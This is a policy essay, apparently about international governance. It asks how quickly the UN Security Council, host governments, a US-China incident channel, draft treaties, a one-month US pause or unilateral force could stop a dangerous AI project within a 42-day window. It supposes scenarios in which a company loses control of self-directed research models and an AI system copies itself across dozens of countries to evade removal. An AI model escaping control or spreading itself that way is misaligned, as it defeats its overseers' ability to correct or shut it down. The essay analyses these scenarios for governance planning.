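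The Council could hear from Bengio or a worried employee on day 1, because nine members can invite anybody to brief it and no one can veto the invitation. Getting evidence from someone who doesn't want to give it is much harder. In 1945 the great powers declared that they could veto a decision to open an investigation, because an investigation might eventually lead to enforcement.

### Forty-two days

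Suppose that on day 0 the Council's members receive credible evidence of a dangerous AI system, and on day 42 the harm becomes irreversible. The table shows the response times from earlier crises on that timeline.

| Day | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Council meets | Rwanda, 1994 |
| 1 to 3 | A veto, then referral to the General Assembly | Ukraine, 2022 |
| 6 | The Assembly votes | Ukraine, 2022 |
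| 17 | The Council imposes duties on all states | Terrorism, 2001 |
| 37 | The Council adopts a bargain with inspections | Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 |
| 41 | Inspectors arrive, or the Council authorizes a mission | Syria, 2013; Rwanda, 1994 |
| 42 | The harm becomes irreversible | Assumed |

Every step on the calendar would fit, but only just, and only because day 0 is the day governments find out about the danger. If the danger had begun ten days earlier, as with the Hugging Face intrusion, they would have 32 days left, and both the bargain and the mission would come too late. If it had begun 70 days earlier, the median delay for published agent incidents, the harm would have been irreversible for four weeks before the Council met.

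### A project in the United States or China

In this version, a US company's models are doing their own research, and other governments expect the company to lose control of them by day 42. Any Council member could ask for a meeting on day 1. The United States could not veto the meeting, but it could try to keep the item off the agenda, which takes seven votes against or abstentions. On day 2 or 3 the Council would vote on a draft demanding a pause, and the United States would veto it. China would do the same for a Chinese company. In either case, the sponsors might not call a vote because they expect the veto.

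Nine members could then refer the matter to the General Assembly, which might vote by day 6. A resolution would probably get fewer than the 141 votes the Assembly gave Ukraine. On 25 November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the civilian uses of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). (Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives 42 abstentions.) The United States and the European Union objected to the text. A recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority, which would have been 91 of those 136 votes, twelve more than the draft received. The comparison is rough, because the draft was about development and the vote was partly about Russia. But the vote suggests that states might split into their usual camps over AI even when nothing urgent is at stake.

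The scenario resembles Ukraine up to day 6, and then Hungary in 1956, when the General Assembly told Soviet troops to leave and nobody could make them. A coalition could impose its own sanctions, since Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make equipment and chips that a US project would need later. But in 36 days the project could finish its work on the computers it already had.

An AI emergency would be harder to prove than Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russian tanks were visible in commercial satellite photographs, but the proof of a runaway AI project would be in a company's test results. A foreign government that had obtained those results by spying would have to expose its source to present them to the Council, and other members would remember the false US claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The project also wouldn't be breaking any rule as clear as the ban on invading a neighbour.

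The other big difference, a more hopeful one, is that Washington or Beijing might be as frightened of the project as everyone else, whereas Russia's government wanted its invasion. Either government could stop a project on its own soil without troops, by ordering one company to halt or its electricity supplier to cut the power. It might hold back for fear that its rival would carry on. A Council resolution binding both countries to pause could ease that fear, which would give both a reason not to veto it.

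That would be a bargain like the one over Syria's chemical weapons, where inspectors could check what the government had declared. For AI, there is no agreed way to confirm that a rival has stopped. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei and Guterres were still asking states to develop ways to do this, so two governments starting on day 0 would have to invent them during the talks.

### A project in a state without a veto

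If the same project were in a country with no veto and no permanent member protecting it, the Council could move much faster. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council, including China and Russia, voted unanimously to impose sanctions. The quick vote didn't stop the programme, and North Korea has tested five more bombs since.

If a permanent member did protect the state, the case would look more like Syria. A first draft would fail within days. The protector might accept a bargain later if it feared something worse, as Russia did in 2013 when US warships were near Syria. On Syria's timetable, the resolution would pass on day 37 and inspectors would arrive on day 41, with a day to spare.

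Inspectors in an AI emergency would have much less to work with than those in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had its own experts, and no UN body has a comparable staff for AI. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but the state under inspection might treat British staff as spies. Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying in the 1990s, with some justification. Syria's declared chemicals weighed about 1,300 tonnes and had to leave by ship, whereas someone could copy an AI model abroad in hours. Inspectors at a shut-down data centre could not be sure that no copy existed.

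An AI emergency would be easier in one respect, because the Council could take some measures without troops. If the project rented computers abroad, the host governments could switch them off on the day of the vote. Outside suppliers could stop sending chips and spare parts. However, a data centre inside the country would keep running even if its foreign connections were cut.

Troops would arrive too late. In Rwanda, the UN had only a tenth of its enlarged force in place 69 days after the Council voted for it. A state with aircraft in range could bomb a data centre within hours. Council authorization would make the attack lawful but not faster, and some governments would not wait for it. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites without authorization in June 2025.

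The Council's freedom to act would also depend on who owned the project. A laboratory in a small country might belong to an American company and run on American chips. The United States could then stop it without the Council, or veto action against it as it would for a laboratory in California.

### An escaped system that no state wants

In this scenario, an AI system has copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries, and by day 42 it will have spread too widely for anyone to remove. This is the most favorable case for the Council, because each state could disconnect the computers on its own territory, and nobody would need to fight or get a host government's permission to enter. The Council has also acted in less time than this before. It condemned the attacks of September 2001 on day 1 and imposed duties on every state by day 17.

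For the same reason, most governments could act on day 1 under their own laws, without the Council. A resolution would matter for states that refused to act or did not know how. It might also settle what other countries could do about computers in those states. Britain and France, for example, have publicly disagreed about whether a remote operation on another country's computers breaks international law by itself, and the Council could explicitly authorize such an operation.

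But seventeen days is a long time in an AI emergency. If a state disconnected its computers on day 2, the system could be copied back on day 3 from a neighbour that was still waiting for instructions. Council members would have to write states' duties in the first few days, ideally from a text they had agreed before the emergency.

A dispute over naming the World Health Organization delayed the Council's COVID-19 resolution, even though the virus threatened every member. An AI resolution could stall over what to call the technology. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "superintelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence", and Kratsios used the new word in the Council. Assigning blame would be a more serious obstacle. The developer's home state might veto any text that named the culprit, so the sponsors would probably have to leave the name out, as the Council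 did after the sarin attack on Ghouta.

The technical evidence could cause as much delay. To find the copies, other governments would need to know how the system got into computers and what traces it left. The developer and its government might withhold this information because attackers could also use it to break in. Rival governments might suspect that the "escape" was a cover for a state cyberattack. Independent experts could reassure them if the Council had some on call.

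At least one state would probably also want to keep the system, because a model able to spread across dozens of countries would be valuable to an intelligence service. Some governments might secretly keep a copy while voting to delete the rest. Syria hid part of its chemical stockpile from inspectors for years, and a copied model would be easier to hide because it would fit on a few disks.

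## Who could decide in time if the Council could not?

The government of the country where a dangerous AI system is running could decide fastest, because it can order a company to stop without asking any other state. If that government refuses or doesn't know about the danger, the other options depend on a rival's cooperation, a treaty that no state has signed, or a few states willing to use force without the Council's authorization.

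| Route | Who decides | How fast | Who can block it | Who would accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host government's own law | President, minister or regulator | Hours or days after learning of the danger | Courts, or the leader's own reluctance | The host country, and rivals if they can check |
| US-China incident channel | The two leaders | Hours for a warning, unknown for a decision | Either government | Probably most states |
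| Ready-made agreement | Each government that signs | Days to sign, usually months to take effect | Each government, for itself | Those that sign |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | A majority of 15 states, or one state alone for force | 24 hours before a vote | No single state, once it has joined | Its members, which may not include the United States or China |
| One-month US pause | An expert panel, then the US government | Days, if the panel already exists | The president, Congress or courts | US allies, and perhaps China |
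| Force by a few states | The states that attack | Hours to months | Each partner, or the target by threatening retaliation | The attackers and their friends |

### The host government

Governments can restrict a company within days when they want to. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. On 2 July, China's internet regulator barred it from signing up new users, and on 4 July it told app stores to remove Didi's main app.

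A US president can move as fast but should expect a lawsuit. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to begin. A federal judge ruled against him 21 days later, but higher courts suspended that ruling. The Supreme Court decided on 2 June that Truman had exceeded his powers. The seizure lasted 55 days, longer than the 42-day emergency imagined earlier.

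An AI company could cite the 1952 ruling, so a president would be safer relying on a statute. Congress doesn't appear to have passed one for halting a dangerous AI project, so government lawyers would probably have to stretch older laws on foreign threats, defence production or communications. The European Commission can order developers to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, but that power wouldn't cover a model still inside an American laboratory.

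A government can't use any of these powers against a danger it hasn't heard about. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Twenty-four hours is fast enough for most emergencies, but the developer must first notice the problem and judge it correctly.

A company would lose some days or weeks of work to a mistaken order, and the government could cancel the order the next morning. A government could abuse the power to punish a company it dislikes, as some investors suspected in Didi's case. Courts and a short expiry date would limit the abuse.

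A host government that wants the project to continue is harder to deal with. President Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he said at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He objects to international control, which doesn't rule out an American order to an American company. But such an order would not reassure Beijing unless Chinese officials could check that the company had obeyed it.

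### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. US and Chinese officials had held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, apparently without a second round.

Five days after the New York talks, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one calls the same body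 the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Unlike Council members, who must agree on one text, two governments can publish different versions.

The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. On 10 November, 46 days after the announcement, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

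The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the next dialogue was due on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place or that anyone had used the channel. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the channel went unused, because a government might well keep a warning secret.

Experts have suggested different thresholds for using the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The July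 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might not have met Chan's threshold.

Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and technical staff to judge the reports. Chinese commentators want similar things. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wrote that the two sides had to settle which incidents to report, how soon, and what should happen if one side failed to report (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

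The leaders themselves agree quickly but vaguely. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put this in a written statement. Trump also said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI. When a reporter asked what those were, he answered that they hadn't gone into definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

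A crisis channel is useful only if the other side answers. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 the US defence secretary asked for a call just after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and his Chinese counterpart declined. Relations between the two militaries have since recovered. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and a maritime safety meeting in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

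But quarrels over trade and chips have continued. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which Beijing called "economic coercion". Two weeks later, US agencies warned American firms about doing business in China (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends regular contact, and these quarrels are a good reason for it. Officials who already know each other are more likely to pick up the phone during a quarrel, though leaders can forbid it, as they did when China refused calls in 2022 and 2023.

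A government might also be afraid to send a warning. If Washington told Beijing that an American company had lost control of a powerful model, it would reveal that the model existed and was poorly secured. Beijing might try to steal the model or speed up its own work. A warning that covered only the affected computers and the traces to look for would give away less. Even then, the channel could only pass on information, and each government would still have to decide what to do at home.

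### Texts written before a crisis

Researchers at Chatham House, a London research institute, think governments should prepare to use a crisis, because they won't agree without one. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China, they say, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. They expect a serious accident to weaken this resistance, and they want several things ready beforehand:

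- treaty texts in separate parts, so that governments can adopt the ones they need;
- agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, written into those texts;
- national laws that define who takes decisions in an AI crisis and what triggers their powers;
- AI safety institutes with a formal role in responding to a crisis, and tools to shut down models.

An existing treaty can save a lot of time. Syria could join the Chemical Weapons Convention 24 days after the Ghouta attack because other states had finished negotiating it two decades earlier. The Convention would normally have bound Syria 30 days later, but Syria promised to apply it at once.

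The paper's own examples are less encouraging about speed. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 26 April 1986, which led to new international safety rules. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents 153 days after the explosion, too late to help with Chernobyl, where the Soviet government had said nothing publicly for two days. An AI crisis that lasted only weeks might likewise end before governments agreed on how to respond.

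A crisis doesn't always make permanent members less willing to use their vetoes, either. The dispute over how to mention the World Health Organization, which delayed the Council's COVID-19 resolution, arose partly from the crisis itself. A text drafted in advance would have helped only if members had already agreed on that wording.

A red line can leave the response undecided. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line for him. After the Ghouta attack a year later, he still had to decide what to do, and he asked Congress to authorize force. A red line in an AI agreement would save time only if the agreement also said who decides whether someone has crossed it and what happens next. Governments find those clauses the hardest to accept, because they can't know in advance which country's company will be involved.

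### Treaties without a veto

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have required signatories to ban the training of any AI system above an agreed amount of computing power, and to prepare and test emergency response plans. The draft left the agency that would enforce the cap to later negotiations, so it did not settle how states would vote in an emergency. It is now mostly of historical interest, because no government took it up and companies have since trained much larger models.

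*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is more detailed. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that an AI system far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty would ban developing such a system and create an agency with a fifteen-member executive council. The Security Council's five permanent members would always have seats, and other parties would elect the remaining ten.

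Every member of this council would have one vote, and most decisions would need a simple majority. No member would have a veto. Two-thirds of the members, or ten states, must be present. The draft contains several shortcuts for emergencies:

| Decision | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a declared training run that shows worrying behaviour | The agency | None stated |
| Tighten limits on training, chips or research at once | The agency's director-general | Lasts 30 days unless the council approves it |
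| Confirm a change to the limits | Majority of members present and voting | A vote if there is no consensus after 24 hours |
| Inspect a suspected site | Majority of the council, so eight votes | The host must give access within 24 hours |
| Attack or sabotage an AI project | Any one member state | No prior vote; the council reviews it afterwards |

The 30-day rule is the most useful idea here because it lets an official act first but requires governments to agree before the measure becomes lasting. It works only if the agency already has staff, inspectors and a list of the world's large chip clusters. The draft would also give states 120 days to put those clusters in declared facilities, so governments would have to sign it before an emergency.

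The option in the last row is much more dangerous. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone was building a banned system could seize chips, sabotage a project or bomb a data centre, including in a country that had never joined the treaty. It would have to use force only as a last resort, keep it proportionate and publish its reasons. Outside emergencies it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but it would decide for itself whether there was an emergency.

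The draft treaty relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but most lawyers would say that a company training a model is not an armed attack. States could agree to let others act on their territory, but they couldn't consent on behalf of states that stayed out, and the Charter would override the treaty if the two conflicted. The draft would require parties to promise not to retaliate, but a state outside the treaty, such as a nuclear-armed one, would have made no such promise.

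African governments have tried a standing permission with stricter conditions. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorized 5,000 troops for Burundi and gave the government 96 hours to accept them. Burundi refused, and the following month African heads of state decided not to send troops without its consent. So far, African governments have not abused the power but have been too reluctant to use it, probably because they decide together and each can imagine being the next target. Neither restraint would apply to a power that a single state could use.

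The United States and China are unlikely to sign such a treaty. Eight states could send inspectors into an American laboratory over the US government's objection, and the inspectors would want the same information that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot share. The drafters argue that governments would accept this if they understood the danger. That may be true, but a government that frightened could stop its own companies without a treaty. It would need one mainly to be sure that its rivals had stopped too.

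### A one-month American pause

One proposal on an online forum would need only one country to start. The United States would commit in advance to a one-month pause in AI development once a panel of experts found that AI had crossed an agreed threshold. The president would then have to break a public promise to continue development, rather than find the courage to stop it. Like snapback, the promise changes what happens if nobody acts.

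A month is about long enough to negotiate an agreement. Kerry and Lavrov reached theirs on Syria in less time, but at the same pace the pause would need a week's extension to cover a Council vote. The commitment would have to specify who could extend the pause, because if work automatically resumed on day 31, a rival could wait for the pause to end.

It would also have to define what the pause covers. A company that stopped training new models but let its existing ones continue doing AI research could be ready to move much faster on day 31. Stopping the research too would mean pausing most of the company's own use of its best models, which outsiders would find hard to check.

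Critics can reasonably ask why the United States should pause for a month when China has promised nothing. How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If the lead is longer than a month, the United States would keep it after one false alarm but could lose it after a series of them. The pause would be more useful if China matched it, and the incident channel would be the obvious way to ask.

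Companies would lobby over who sat on the panel, and a president could ignore its finding unless Congress had written the commitment into law. The panel would also need secret test results, and other governments would learn from a published finding that an American company had something worth stealing. Giving members regular access to test results would help, because they could judge the evidence before a company's lawyers had prepared it. The risk of theft would remain, but a government that had stopped the work could at least use the month to improve the company's security.

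### Force without authorization

NATO acted without the Council's approval over Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia with a mostly Albanian population. In September 1998 the Council demanded under Chapter VII that Yugoslav forces stop attacking civilians there, but it did not authorize force. Russia and China would have vetoed a draft that did. On 15 January 1999 Serbian forces killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March, after peace talks in France failed. Two days later, a Russian draft demanding an end to the bombing failed in the Council by three votes to twelve.

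The bombing lasted 78 days, until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw. On 10 June the Council authorized an international force for Kosovo by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up on Sweden's initiative, concluded in 2000 that NATO's campaign was "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered it illegal because the Council had not authorized it, and legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

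NATO took 68 days to attack after the killings at Račak, because its 19 members had to agree unanimously and most wanted to try negotiation first. A single state can attack sooner, as Israel did in June 2025 when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A coalition large enough to look legitimate will probably need weeks, even without having to win over Russia or China.

The commission's reasoning would be hard to apply to a dangerous AI project. In Kosovo, journalists could film the refugees, and diplomats had been negotiating for months. In an AI emergency, governments might have only a company's test results and a forecast, and no time to show that talks had failed. Supporters of early action could reply that far more lives might be at risk, but people outside the coalition would have to take that on trust.

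The Kosovo campaign also did harm that its planners had not expected. After the bombing started, Yugoslav forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of the province. The commission found that NATO had made the expulsions easier to carry out but had not provoked them. On 7 May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had relied on faulty maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. An attack on a hidden AI project would also depend on intelligence to identify the right building, which might look like an ordinary warehouse.

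Yugoslavia could not strike back at Washington or London, but China, Russia and the United States could each retaliate if attacked. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage might keep the peace, because a state that expected its rivals to disable any attempt at AI dominance would have less reason to try. The sabotage they had in mind ranged from cyberattacks to, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Their argument borrows from nuclear deterrence. But a missile launch is easy to recognize, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether an AI project was a bid for dominance or ordinary research.

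Other states may also copy the precedent for their own purposes. When President Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine, he complained that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Council's permission. He would very probably have invaded anyway, but the bombing made it harder for NATO governments to argue that only the Council may authorize force.

### What a slow vote protects against

On 20 August 1998, 13 days after bombers attacked two US embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. US officials said the factory had made an ingredient of nerve gas, and their main evidence was a soil sample collected in secret. Sudan asked the Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request and nobody went. Some US officials later doubted the evidence. A government could make a similar mistake about an AI laboratory,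 because the same chips can be used in a hospital, a weapons programme or a dangerous training run.

Acting without the Council did more harm in Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. The United States and Britain could not get nine votes for war and invaded anyway on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, so the members who refused to authorize the invasion had been right to ask for more time.

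Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several parties can each take a drastic step alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is likely to take it, even if all of them mean well. Suppose that each of *n* governments has a probability *p* of believing that a system must be destroyed. The chance that at least one of them believes it is:

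1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table compares three rules for a group of 15 governments that judge independently. Each government has a 5 per cent chance of believing a false alarm and a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a danger that is real but hard to prove. Both percentages are invented for the example.

| Rule | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of acting on a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government may act | 54% | More than 99% |
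| Three must agree | 4% | 87% |
| Eight must agree | Less than one in five million | 5% |

A rule that lets any one government act produces a mistaken attack more than half the time. A majority rule almost never does, but it also misses 95 per cent of real dangers. Requiring three governments to agree does fairly well on both counts. Real governments would do worse, because they share intelligence and can all be misled by the same source. Several governments that opposed the invasion of Iraq also suspected that it held banned weapons.

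The number of governments that must agree to a step should depend on whether they could undo it. Three governments, or even one official, might be enough to order a 30-day pause or send inspectors, since a mistake would delay a company by only a month. Bombing a data centre in another country could start a war, so it should need far more agreement. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does the opposite, requiring eight states to vote for an inspection but letting one state attack alone.
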